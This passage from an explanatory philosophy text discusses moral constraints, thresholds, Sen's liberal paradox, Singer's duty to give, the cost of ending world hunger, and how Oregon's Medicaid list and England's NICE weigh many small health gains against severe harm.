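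Omelas is a clear example of using someone, because without the child there is no happiness. Whether the Full plan uses Cal depends on how it harms him. If planners pay for the food by selling parts of his body, they use him. If they build an irrigation dam and the flood crushes his legs, they don't, because the crops would have grown just as well had he lived elsewhere. This account gives Cal less protection against harm as a side effect, which is the harm that public projects most often cause. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson also offers a counterexample to it, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the tram would kill them anyway if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the tram then uses him, but many people still think it permissible, and they doubt that a few extra metres of track could make it murder.

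No account fits all these judgements. But the accounts agree that the surgeon acts wrongly, since he both kills the visitor and uses him, and that it is wrong for citizens to keep a child locked up because its misery makes them happy.

### Consent and compensation

If an adult freely offered to take the child's place, much of what is wrong with Omelas would disappear. The others might still do wrong by accepting, but they would not be forcing anyone to suffer. How much anyone could have a duty to give is a separate question.

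The child cannot consent, and it is hard to see who could consent for it. Ivan makes a related point about a general who set his hounds on an eight-year-old boy. The boy's mother may forgive the general for what she suffered, but Ivan thinks she has no right to forgive him for what her son suffered. Parents can consent to a painful operation for their child's own good, but that authority doesn't extend to making the child suffer for the city's benefit.

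Hypothetical consent is weaker than actual consent. If a million people really agreed, in return for food, to draw lots for who would be maimed, the loser would at least have to explain why the agreement no longer held. If nobody asked them, we can say only that Cal would have agreed before he knew he would be the one maimed, and he can reply that he now knows and never agreed.

Compensation could answer Rawls's complaint. Compared with No plan, Cal loses 7 units under the Full plan, while Ann and Ben gain 15 between them. If they could give 7 of these to Cal, he would be as well off as before and they would still be 8 units better off. But welfare isn't money, and perhaps no amount of money would make up for the loss of his legs. The citizens of Omelas can't compensate the child at all, because even a kind word would end the bargain.

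Even if people are fully compensated, we still have to ask whether they may be forced to bear the cost. Many legal systems let the state take someone's land for a railway if it pays them, but not their kidney. Nozick asked why we shouldn't allow people to cross any boundary as long as they pay afterwards. He answered that everyone would live in fear of some injuries even knowing they would be compensated, and that paying only enough to cover the loss gives all the benefit of the exchange to the person who forced it. Cal would get just enough to make up for losing his legs, while in a free sale he could have asked for much more.

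### How many lives would be enough?

Someone who holds that a constraint is absolute must refuse to maim Cal even to save a billion people. Bob Ross accepted this, saying that he would not torture one child even to prevent the immediate annihilation of humanity. Another participant pointed out that the child would then die along with everyone else. The refusal would spare the child torture but save nobody's life. Nozick mostly avoided the question of whether people may violate constraints to avert a moral catastrophe.

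Most defenders of constraints accept some limit to them. On threshold views, a constraint holds until enough is at stake. Brink (2023) describes a moderate form of deontology (the family of theories that includes constraints) in which rights are defeasible, meaning that a right counts towards the final verdict but stronger considerations can defeat it.

The usual objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose we may kill one person to save a thousand but not to save 999. If 999 people are in danger, we may not kill the potential victim, but once one more person wanders into danger, we may. The newcomer's life is worth no more than anyone else's, yet his arrival has apparently cancelled the potential victim's right not to be killed. Somebody who wanted the victim dead could even lead the thousandth person into danger on purpose.

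One answer is that the boundary is vague, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap. We can be sure that saving five lives is too few to justify killing one person, and that saving a billion is enough, without knowing exactly where the change comes. A better answer is to give the constraint against killing a weight. If the wrong of killing counts for as much as 999 deaths on top of the victim's own, the reasons for and against balance at a thousand lives saved, and saving one more justifies the killing. The victim's right doesn't change at that point. Choosing the weight requires judgement, but so does choosing how much priority to give the worse off, and utilitarians also choose a weight when they set it at zero.

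The weight given to a constraint has to be consistent with the reason for having it. If Cal may object that other people's gains don't repay his loss, his objection is just as true when a million people gain. Anyone who accepts a threshold should therefore treat the separateness of persons as a strong reason against using him, but not as a reason that makes such trades impossible to justify.

A threshold can also depend on how welfare is distributed, not just on the total. Norcross reports Thomson's view that enough good can justify infringing a right, but only if the good is suitably distributed, and not if it consists of tiny benefits to a great many people. On this view, better meals for five billion people could not justify maiming Cal, however large the total benefit. Like limited aggregation, this view would need a cutoff above which a benefit to one person is no longer tiny.

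### One killing to prevent two

Suppose that Dora can stop Eric and Fay from each murdering someone, but only by murdering a third person herself. A constraint against murder forbids her to do it. This is puzzling because, if murder is so terrible, it seems there should be as little of it as possible. Nozick called the alternative, minimising total rights violations, a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. For him, rights limit what each person may do in pursuing goals, including the goal of reducing rights violations.

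Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel defended this by appealing to people's status. If Dora were permitted to kill, everyone would be someone whom others may kill to prevent more killing. The constraint rules this out, so although more people may die under it, everyone, including those who die, has a stronger claim against others. Shelly Kagan replied that the constraint lowers everyone's status in another way, because others must leave them to die when saving them would require a killing. The appeal to status explains what defenders of constraints value, but it doesn't show why Eric's and Fay's victims should value it more than their lives.

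### Can a ranking contain a constraint?

If everyone's choices are to promote one ranking of outcomes, an act can be forbidden only if its outcome ranks below that of something else the person could do. So to forbid Dora's killing, "Eric and Fay kill" must rank above "Dora kills". Suppose the same constraint applies to Eric, who could stop Dora and Fay by killing someone, and that in each case a bystander could, and ought to, stop Fay with a harmless phone call. These judgements require the following ranking.

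| Ranks higher | Ranks lower | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eric and Fay kill | Dora kills | Dora must not kill to stop the other two |
| Dora kills | Dora and Fay kill | A phone call would stop Fay |
| Dora and Fay kill | Eric kills | Eric must not kill to stop the other two |
| Eric kills | Eric and Fay kill | A phone call would stop Fay |

The last outcome is the same as the first, so the ranking puts it above itself, which no ranking can do. One ranking shared by everyone therefore cannot include both the constraint and the plain judgement that we should prevent a killing when a phone call is enough.

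We could try to break the circle by recording people's reasons, so that "Dora kills to stop two others" is a different outcome from "Dora kills". A shared ranking could then place this preventive killing below the two ordinary ones. But everyone would have to promote that ranking, so a bystander who could call and stop Dora would have to do so, knowing that two people would die instead of one. The puzzle also returns if three other people are about to commit preventive killings and Dora can stop them by committing one herself. If three are worse than one, she must kill under the shared ranking.

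An agent-relative ranking, which depends on who is acting, avoids this. For example, each person could count every killing by someone else as −1 and every killing they commit as −10.

| | Dora kills one person | Eric and Fay kill one each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dora's ranking | −10 | −2 |
| Eric's ranking | −1 | −11 |
| A bystander's ranking | −1 | −2 |

Dora now does best by not killing, until the number of murders she would prevent reaches a threshold of eleven. But this is only how Dora ranks the outcomes, and Eric and the bystander rank her killing higher. All three may be following the same moral theory, but they don't share an objective.

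Parfit showed in 1984 that such theories can also defeat themselves. Suppose that Dora and Eric each set three deadly traps last year and now regret it. Each has time to disarm either one of their own traps or two of the other's. Disarming one of their own improves the outcome's score for them by 10, while disarming two of the other's improves it by only 2, so each disarms one of their own. Four people die, and the outcome scores −22 for each of them. If each had disarmed two of the other's traps, two people would have died, and the outcome would have scored −11 for each. Both would therefore have done better by the theory's own standards if both had ignored it.

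Defenders of constraints can say that a constraint is not an aim to minimise one's own killings. If Dora could disable two of her traps only by killing someone now, killing would come out higher in her ranking, since −10 is better than −20, but most people who believe in constraints would still forbid it. A ranking could match that judgement by giving extra weight to what she does at the moment of choice. But her ranking today would then differ from her ranking tomorrow, so she would not share an objective even with her later self.

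It seems simpler to leave constraints out of the ranking. Everyone could agree that two murders are worse than one and that the phone call is right, and also accept that they are not permitted to murder someone to improve the world. As with limited aggregation, people then shouldn't always bring about the outcome that the common ranking puts higher.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Personal rights can also conflict with a collective ranking when nobody is in danger. In a majority vote between the Full and Partial plans, Cal has only one of three votes on what happens to his own body. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that works for every pattern of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Giving Cal a special say therefore breaks one of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia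 of Philosophy accepts that treating the options differently may sometimes be justified, as when a jury needs more than a simple majority to convict because the law presumes innocence.

Sen asked in 1970 what happens if people have the final say on some private matters. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

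| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude decides whether he reads the book or nobody does, society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". If Lewd has the same right, society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto principle puts "Prude" above "Lewd", and every option ranks below another.

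The example generalises. Suppose that one person has the final say between x and y, and another between z and w. Let the first rank the options w, x, y, z and the second y, z, w, x, and let everyone else also prefer w to x and y to z. The first person's right puts x above y, the second's puts z above w, and the Pareto principle puts w above x and y above z. Society must then rank x above y, y above z, z above w and w above x, which is a cycle. If the two pairs share one option, a cycle arises as in the book example. If they are the same pair, the two rights conflict whenever the two people disagree about it. So no method that works for every combination of preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle, give at least two people the final say on one pair each, and avoid cycles. Unlike the proof of Arrow's theorem, this proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives.

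The main criticism is that Sen misdescribed rights. Nozick argued that people rule out some states of the world by exercising their rights, and that any social ranking applies only to those that remain. On this view, a right to choose what I read is not a power to fix how society ranks two complete states of the world. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed the criticism in 1992 with an example about shirts. Suppose I want to match your shirt, and each of us must choose white or blue without knowing the other's choice. I choose blue and you choose white, so I would rather have worn white. On Sen's account, society has gone against my preference on a matter where I have the final say. But I chose my own shirt and nobody interfered, so it is hard to believe that anyone violated my right.

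This is a better account of rights, but it doesn't remove the conflict with unanimity. If Prude and Lewd each use their right, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer the reverse. They could sign a contract in which Prude promises to read it and Lewd promises not to. Sen doubted that this would solve the problem, since each would want to break the contract, and enforcing it would mean policing what people read in private. Someone who values liberty may accept that people will sometimes use it in ways that leave everyone less satisfied.

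On Nozick's account, the Full plan isn't among the options to rank unless Cal offers his body. If he doesn't, the sum, maximin, square roots and logarithms all favour the Partial plan over No plan. But Nozick also compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. If he was right, the tax is ruled out too, and Ann and Ben eat only if Cal chooses to feed them.

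## How much must a person give up to feed others?

Even if nobody is allowed to take Cal's money or his legs, he might have a duty to offer them. Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* is the best-known argument that well-off people have a demanding duty of this kind. Giving What We Can reprints it, with a later postscript, as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Singer wrote the essay in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, but all donors together had given £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, about a thirtieth of what it expected to spend on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

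### Singer's argument

The argument has three premises, the last of which Singer mostly takes for granted.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. Well-off people can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would otherwise buy matters far less.

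Singer concludes that it is wrong for them not to give. Most people call such gifts charity, meaning that it is good to give but not wrong to keep the money.

The second premise is the strong version of Singer's principle. Someone who follows it keeps giving until another gift would cause her and her dependants as much suffering as it would prevent. Singer accepts that this would bring her close to a refugee's standard of living, and he thinks the strong version is correct. He also offers a moderate version, which requires people to prevent something very bad only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. A giver could then keep enough for a decent life, but she could not buy new clothes just to look smart.

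Neither version permits feeding Ann with stolen money, because Singer counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice. But people can easily avoid the moderate version's demands. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that they can regard being well dressed as morally significant without being obviously irrational. Singer conceded in his postscript that this makes the moderate version too weak.

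### The pond and the envelope

Singer's example is a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy his clothes, but he clearly ought to do it. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger compared this case with another, in which a woman gets a letter from the children's charity UNICEF and correctly believes that sending $100 will save more than thirty children. She throws the letter away, and the children die. Most people condemn anyone who would leave the child in the pond, but they judge the woman much less harshly, although she could have saved more lives.

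The child in the pond is close and easy to see, and perhaps nobody else can help. Unger varied the cases to argue that such differences don't matter morally. Singer had already rejected two of them. He thought distance irrelevant once relief organisations could direct aid to a refugee almost as well as a neighbour could. He also thought a man at the pond is no less obliged to act because several bystanders are doing nothing. Unger blamed our different reactions partly on a feeling of futility, since millions of children will still be in danger whatever one person gives. But saving one of those children through a donation is worth as much as saving the child in the pond.

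McKinsey (1981) argues in *Obligations to the Starving* that the pond is a misleading model. If a donor must save each starving person she could save cheaply, she must save thousands, which she can't do. He compares her to someone whose rowing boat has room for ten when hundreds are drowning. The rower ought to save ten people, but he isn't obliged to save any particular person. Singer can accept this, because saving one person means not saving another, which is a sacrifice of comparable importance. McKinsey adds that it would be unseemly to accuse people of wrongdoing for devoting their resources to curing a disease instead of relieving hunger. His argument gives donors some freedom to choose whom they help, but it doesn't reduce how much they must give.

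### After the first rescue

The price in Unger's letter was far below current estimates. *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025 by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, lists four programmes and puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. These averages cover money that GiveWell directed in 2022–2024, and costs vary widely between places. For malaria medicine, for example, GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* gives a range of $2,000 to $7,000.

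These prices are statistical estimates. In a Nigerian example from GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023), a month's medicine costs $1.37, and each child takes it for 4.4 months on average. So $3,000 would treat about 500 children, nearly all of whom would have survived anyway. GiveWell assumes that the medicine reduces malaria deaths by 46 percent, and that 70 percent of those deaths happen in the high season. *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication* calls the evidence shaky, because the measured effect is small and imprecise and some children in the studies received other treatments at the same time. But even if saving a life cost twice as much as estimated, that would be far less than most people would spend to save a child in front of them.

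Suppose Grace has $60,000 a year after tax and $4,500 saves a life. Her first gift leaves her with $55,500. Another child now needs $4,500, and by giving it Grace would still lose nothing comparable to a life, so the same argument applies. After ten gifts she has $15,000 left to live on. She gave up some comfort each time, but over all ten gifts she may have given up a home, a family and a secure old age. She can't expect the requests to run out, because more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. The strong principle would also require her to work longer if she could earn more by doing so. Singer accepted that in present conditions people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering.

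### Permission to keep something back

Arthur thought that people may give their own interests greater weight simply because those interests are theirs. Singer replied that this conflicts with the impartiality that is part of moral judgement. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler defended a limited version of Arthur's idea. He argued that people may promote the best outcome if they wish, but may also count their own losses more heavily than other people's, up to some multiple.

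How much Grace must give depends heavily on the size of the multiple, which Scheffler's permission leaves open. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and that the people Grace could help live on $1,000 a year and are so numerous that her gifts barely change their average income. An impartial Grace would keep giving until she too had about $1,000. If she may count her own losses ten times over, she may stop at $10,000. If she may count them forty times over, she may stop at $40,000, having given away a third of her income.

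Shelly Kagan objected that the same permission also seems to allow people to harm others. If Cal may give his own interests ten times the weight of other people's, he could take food from Ann that is worth five units of welfare to her, even if he gains only one. Scheffler can rule this out by adding a constraint against harming people, but he had argued that nobody had found a good reason for such constraints.

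Garrett Cullity set the limit differently in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004). He argued that Grace should consider the total cost of what she has given, not only whether she can afford the next gift. He also appealed to our reasons for helping people. We want them to live long enough to have friends, families and projects, and we think it would not be wrong for them to have these things. It would be strange if Grace had to help others lead a life that would be wrong for her to lead.

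This seems a better reason for a limit than a multiplier of uncertain size. It doesn't protect everything Grace might want, since she can have close friends without expensive holidays. But suppose she has already given away as much as Cullity's limit requires, and then passes a pond where a child is drowning. She can save the child only by ruining a $4,500 watch. Few people would say she may walk on. If she must save this child despite her earlier gifts, Cullity's defenders have to explain why she may refuse the next request by post for $4,500.

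In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), David Sobel questioned the complaint that a morality demands too much. Suppose that Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die unless he gives her one. Many people think that a morality that requires Joe to give up a kidney demands too much. But a morality that lets him keep both leaves Sally to die, and she loses far more than he would have. To call the first morality more demanding, we must already think that the losses a morality requires matter more than the losses it allows, so the complaint can't be our reason for thinking that.

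Defenders of a limit can accept Sobel's argument and look for that reason elsewhere. They might say that Joe's kidneys belong to him, or that his life isn't his own unless he has some control over it. Both are much better reasons for keeping a kidney than for keeping a second car. Once we count what happens to people who go without help, the size of a sacrifice does little by itself to show that it is optional.

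### What ending hunger would cost

In *Ending Hunger by 2030* (May 2024), von Braun, Chichaibelu and colleagues estimated that lifting about 700 million people out of hunger would take an extra $93 billion a year between 2025 and 2030. They ranked ten measures by annual cost per person helped. Agricultural information services cost $29, school meals $51 and new social protection programmes $119. Reaching the first 500 million people would cost $27 billion a year, which leaves $66 billion, or $330 each, for the other 200 million. If the deadline were 2040, the whole programme would cost only $21 billion a year, because cheaper measures such as agricultural research would have time to work.

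The estimate leaves out extreme events and some of the ways the measures might support one another, and it may count some people twice where programmes overlap. In *Ending Hunger Remains the Goal* (February 2026), von Braun repeated the figures but wrote that the world will miss the 2030 target. Money alone can't end armed conflict, which he names as the main cause of acute food insecurity.

*Estimating the cost to end hunger and malnutrition* (Smaller, El Harty and Mouyal, 2024) compares eight studies, whose totals range from $86 billion to $4 trillion. The largest totals include wider goals, such as transforming the food system. Some of the smaller ones count hunger as ended when 3 or 5 percent of a population is still undernourished. The five studies that cover only the United Nations hunger goal give totals from $86 billion to $760 billion. The $93 billion plan would cost $512 billion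 in total, which is within that range.

UN News' *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending* (2025) compares one year's cost, the $93 billion, with ten years of military spending, $21.9 trillion. The cost is about 4 percent of an average year's military spending, not less than 1 percent.

Rich countries have somewhat more than a billion people. If a billion of them shared the cost equally, each would pay $93 a year, or about 25 cents a day. Over the longer period to 2040, each would pay $21. The table shows how the $93 changes if some people don't pay.

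| Who pays | Total if each gives $93 | Needed from each payer for the full $93 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | $93 billion | $93 |
| One person in ten | $9.3 billion | $930 |
| One person in a hundred | $0.93 billion | $9,300 |

An equal share would be unfair to children and people on low incomes, so high earners should presumably pay more. Rich countries also might not have to pay the whole cost. Malhotra's *Big costs, bigger rewards* describes an older estimate of $33 billion a year, of which donors would pay $14 billion and low-income countries $19 billion. If donors paid the same proportion of the $93 billion, each of the billion people would owe about $39.

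### When other people don't pay

Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to make up for other people's failure to give. On his view, the duty to help others is shared, so a person need not sacrifice more than she would have to if everyone did their part. If that amount were $93, she would still owe only $93 even if 99 out of 100 people gave nothing.

Singer anticipated this argument in 1971. If everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the Bengal fund would have enough, but this means that nobody has to give more than £5 only if the others actually give. Since they don't, a person who gives more will prevent more suffering. A rescue case also counts against Murphy. Suppose two children are drowning and each of two passers-by could easily save both. One walks away, and the other pulls out one child, which is her share. It is hard to believe that she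 may leave the second child to drown because the other passer-by walked away.

Murphy is right that Grace has a complaint, but it is against the people who didn't pay. The child did nothing to cause the shortfall and would die because of it. So the unfairness gives Grace a good reason to demand that others contribute, and perhaps some reason to stop at a lower total than she otherwise would, but it doesn't justify stopping at $93.

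She might instead give a round share of her income, such as 10 percent. Giving What We Can, an organisation that Singer's essay inspired, counts 11,189 people who have pledged that much. Critics can fairly call the figure arbitrary. If a billion people with incomes of $50,000 each gave 10 percent, they would raise $5 trillion a year, more than fifty times the estimated cost of ending hunger. But because so few people give, the strong principle requires much more than 10 percent.

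The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson defended moderate standards on the practical ground that people may ignore a moral code that is too demanding. Singer answered that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others do and expect. He also pointed out that this argument concerns only what we should demand of other people. It could support a public standard of 10 percent, but it wouldn't show that Grace is entitled to keep the rest.

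### Spreading the cost by tax

Temkin thinks it is often better to spread a large total burden thinly over very many people than to let a smaller total fall heavily on a few. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, discuss his example of Uhuru, who sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage, a burden of 10,000 units. If she dives in at once, the watch's battery will leak into the water and burden each of the million people who drink it by one unit. The total burden is a hundred times larger if she dives in at once, but on Temkin's principle that is still the better outcome.

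Suppose that 30,000 people each face the same choice with a different child. If they all dive in, each of the million drinkers bears a burden of 30,000 units. If they all remove their watches, 30,000 children bear 10,000 each. The second outcome is better for everyone except the children, and even they suffer less than each drinker would have in the first. Yet when each rescuer's choice is considered separately, Temkin's principle favours diving in. As with Parfit's minutes, trivial burdens can add up to something terrible when they keep falling on the same people.

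Clark and Pummer also argue that the principle is not impartial. Suppose that ten people have welfare levels from 1 to 10, and a change would raise the first nine by two units each and lower the tenth from 10 to 2. The levels would then run from 2 to 11, one unit higher at every position from worst-off to best-off. If it doesn't matter who occupies which position, the change is an improvement. But with the change one person would lose eight units, while without it nine people would each miss a gain of only two, so Temkin's principle counts against it.

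This is a strong objection to Temkin's principle as a ranking of outcomes. It is weaker against the view that the tenth person has a special complaint, as Clark and Pummer allow. The case for using taxes to end hunger doesn't depend on Temkin's principle, because spreading this cost need not increase the total burden.

Suppose again that a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and that everyone in the rich countries has $50,000. Raising $93 billion from four million generous people would take $23,250 from each, almost half of what they have. Their combined loss of welfare would be about a third larger than the combined loss from taxing a billion people $93 each. The tax would therefore be better even on a simple sum of welfare, and it would still be better if waste and administration raised its total cost to $120 billion. Defending it would require Temkin's principle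 only if the extra costs exceeded about $32 billion.

A tax would also meet Murphy's complaint, since everyone would pay. McKinsey's argument explains why the duty might belong to a group. He imagines three people drowning while two others stand on a beach. Either could swim out and save one person, but together they could row a boat that needs two rowers and save all three. The three have a right to be saved by the pair, although none has a right to be saved by either person alone. Similarly, a hungry person may have a claim on the rich countries as a group that she doesn't have on Grace.

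The repeated reservoir case is still a warning to governments, because officials who approve programmes one at a time might never consider the total. A tax of $93 is small, but 200 such taxes would take $18,600 from each person. There is also an economic limit. Singer noted that a country that gave away 40 percent of its output might slow its economy so much that it would give less in total than if it had given 25 percent.

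No government is close to that limit. The G7, a group of large rich economies, committed $24 billion in aid for food security and rural development in 2022, according to von Braun and colleagues, and von Braun has since reported that support is weakening. Singer thought that donors who would leave the matter to governments must first show that withholding their own money makes governments more likely to act. He found it more plausible that a government would take a lack of private giving as a sign that its citizens didn't care.

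### A duty to volunteer

Unlike $93 billion, which people can divide into small payments, the loss of a person's legs can't be shared. If the Full plan needs one victim, it can't go ahead unless somebody takes the worst role.

The blog post *Does The Omelas Kid Have An Obligation To Suffer?* argues against Singer's reasoning on the grounds that anyone who accepts it has a duty to become the child in the locked room. But if a child is already there, an adult who took its place would replace one life of misery with another. Her sacrifice would be comparable to the harm she prevented, so even the strong principle wouldn't require it unless she would suffer much less than the child. The principle might require her to volunteer if the room were empty and everyone in the city would otherwise suffer as badly as she would there, because her suffering would then spare thousands of people the same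 misery.

The moderate principle would not require this, since a life of torment is a significant sacrifice. Scheffler's permission would protect a volunteer only if the benefit to others were not too large. Suppose Cal may count his own losses five times over. If he pays the tax, he loses one unit and Ann and Ben gain seven between them, so he must pay it. If he offered his legs instead, he would lose another six units, which he may count as 30, and Ann and Ben would gain only eight more, so he may refuse. But if the injury fed a thousand pairs like them, they would gain 8,000 units more than from the tax, and he could no longer refuse. A larger multiple would only raise the number of people needed. Cullity's argument protects the volunteer more firmly, because someone who must give up any chance of a normal life has lost what makes helping others worthwhile.

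Fairness suggests a different duty. If a million people will all starve unless one of them is maimed, each person's fair share of the injury is a one-in-a-million chance of suffering it. Although nobody has a duty to volunteer, it might be wrong to refuse to enter a lottery to choose who is maimed, just as it is wrong to refuse to pay one's share of a tax. On Murphy's view, if most people refused to enter, the rest would not have to accept a risk greater than one in a million.

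Someone who freely entered the draw and lost would have promised to accept the result, which Cal never did. Firefighters and soldiers similarly agree to dangerous duties, though their chance of disaster is usually much smaller than the loser's is now. Her promise would not settle whether the others may hold her down and maim her if she changes her mind.

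## How do health systems and the public weigh severe harm against wide benefit?

Health services with limited budgets often have to choose between one patient's expensive treatment and cheap treatments for many others. Some measure every patient's gain in the same unit and add up the gains. The total is close to a single objective, and they use it to decide who gets help.

The unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so a year in a state halfway between them counts as 0.5. A treatment produces 5 QALYs if it adds ten years of life in that state or restores a person from that state to full health for ten years. Like the zero–one rule, the method assumes that everyone's full health is worth the same.

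Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) give an example of how many small gains can outweigh one life. Suppose a chronic ailment is so mild that a patient loses only a thousandth of a QALY each year. Someone who has it from age 20 to 80 loses 0.06 QALYs, while someone who dies at 20 instead of living in good health to 80 loses 60. A thousand cures therefore produce as many QALYs as saving one life. If saving the life costs £60,000 and each cure costs £50, the same money could cure 1,200 people and produce 72 QALYs instead of 60, so a health service that maximises QALYs would fund the cures and let the young person die.

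### Oregon's priority list

In 1990 a commission in the American state of Oregon ranked treatments by cost relative to expected benefit for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state wanted to insure more people by covering fewer treatments, and would pay for treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out. Each entry paired a condition with a treatment, such as pneumonia with antibiotics. The commission estimated how much each treatment would cost and how much it would improve a patient's health, as measured by the Quality of Well-Being Scale. In the standard theory, as the physician David Hadorn explains, ranking treatments by the ratio of cost to expected benefit produces the most health the budget can buy.

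*The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, either of which can kill, ranked about the same as dental caps for exposed tooth pulp. Capping a tooth even ranked above treating appendicitis. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented figures, that a cap costs $40 and produces 0.3 QALYs, while an appendix operation costs $6,000 and produces 45. Both cost about $133 per QALY. The operation does 150 times as much good for its patient, but the commission could cap 150 teeth for the same money, so the two treatments would rank equally, and a cap that cost a dollar less would rank higher.

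The ranking caused public outrage, and the commission never sent it to the state legislature. It then sorted treatments into broad categories, the highest being those that save people from acute fatal illness and restore their health. Cost no longer entered the ranking directly, and the commissioners moved individual treatments by hand when the result still looked wrong. By April 1991 they had ranked 714 pairs. Dixon and Welch (1991), in *Priority setting*, describe the method as a cost-utility formula that also took in public attitudes and values.

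Some experts blamed the first list on bad data. Hadorn blamed cost-effectiveness itself, because it ignores the "rule of rescue", people's wish to give priority to those whose lives are in danger. Baron and Ubel proposed two psychological explanations. One is that people exaggerate how bad minor conditions are when they rate them on a scale. In an earlier study, people rated life with a pea-sized cyst on one hand, which hurt mildly about once a month, at 92 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). Taken literally, this rating makes thirteen cysts worse than a death, which even someone who accepts full aggregation should reject.

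Their other explanation is that people looking at a finished list pay most attention to the size of the benefit and forget about cost. Baron and Ubel asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed each person a ranking based on their own ratings. Twenty-three made no changes. The rest tended to want expensive and highly beneficial treatments moved up, although the average correlations were only about 0.1.

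Both explanations probably account for part of what happened in Oregon, so a commission has good reason to check its ratings before it discards its method. But correcting the ratings would only change how many tooth caps equal an operation, so anyone who thinks no number of caps should outweigh a life would still object.

### What England pays for a QALY

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. NICE justifies using cost-effectiveness by saying that it aims to maximise health gains from a fixed budget, but it departs in several ways from simply adding up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

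NICE says its standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. For more than two decades it was £20,000 to £30,000. The increase took effect on 31 March 2026. It was part of a trade agreement that exempts British drug exports from American tariffs, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). Ministers, not NICE, chose the new figure. NICE accepts that an elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded health service.

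A threshold is needed because money spent on a new drug can't be spent on other patients' care. According to *NICE's new methods*, the moral case for rejecting drugs that are poor value is that the NHS should give due weight both to people who would get the drug and to people who would lose care to fund it. The people who would lose care are hard to identify because NICE does not know which services lose money when it recommends a drug. The industry, however, can estimate how many people would gain, and Marshall (2026) reports an estimate from its trade body in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*.

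In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*, the health economist Rhiannon Tudor Edwards (2026) cites research suggesting that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as the same money spent on treatment. That is roughly £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment. If those estimates are right, the £35,000 spent to gain one QALY from a new drug could instead give other patients about 2.4 QALYs through treatment, or the public about seven through prevention. The NHS would then be treating a gain to the drug's patients as worth more than twice the same gain to patients nobody has identified. Simply adding up QALYs doesn't justify that difference, and the higher threshold makes it larger.

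For drugs that treat very rare diseases, NICE uses a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. Comparing the top of this range with the top of the standard one, NICE values a QALY for a patient with a very rare disease at more than eight times a QALY for a patient with a common one. NICE's reason is that it is difficult to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. That may explain why the drugs are expensive, but a patient with a common disease could fairly ask why her health should count for less.

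### Extra weight for severe disease

NICE also gives more weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions. It compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those of other people of the same age and sex. The weight depends on how many QALYs the patients stand to lose or what share of their future QALYs this is, whichever gives the higher weight. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024; updated September 2026) gives the current cut-offs. The last column shows how the weights change the standard threshold.

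| Share of future QALYs lost | QALYs lost | Weight | Effective threshold per QALY |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Less than 85% | Less than 12 | 1 | £25,000–£35,000 |
| 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 | 1.2 | £30,000–£42,000 |
| At least 95% | At least 18 | 1.7 | £42,500–£59,500 |

A weight of 1.7 means that ten QALYs for the most severely ill count as much as seventeen for patients without extra weight. In Wailoo's simplified example, patients aged 20 can expect to live to 70 at half of full health, instead of to 80 in full health. They would have 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35. Without discounting, this would easily qualify for the highest weight. But NICE discounts future years by 3.5 percent a year, which shrinks the loss to about 13 QALYs, so the weight is only 1.2. The choice of how much to discount future years can therefore change how much one patient counts against another.

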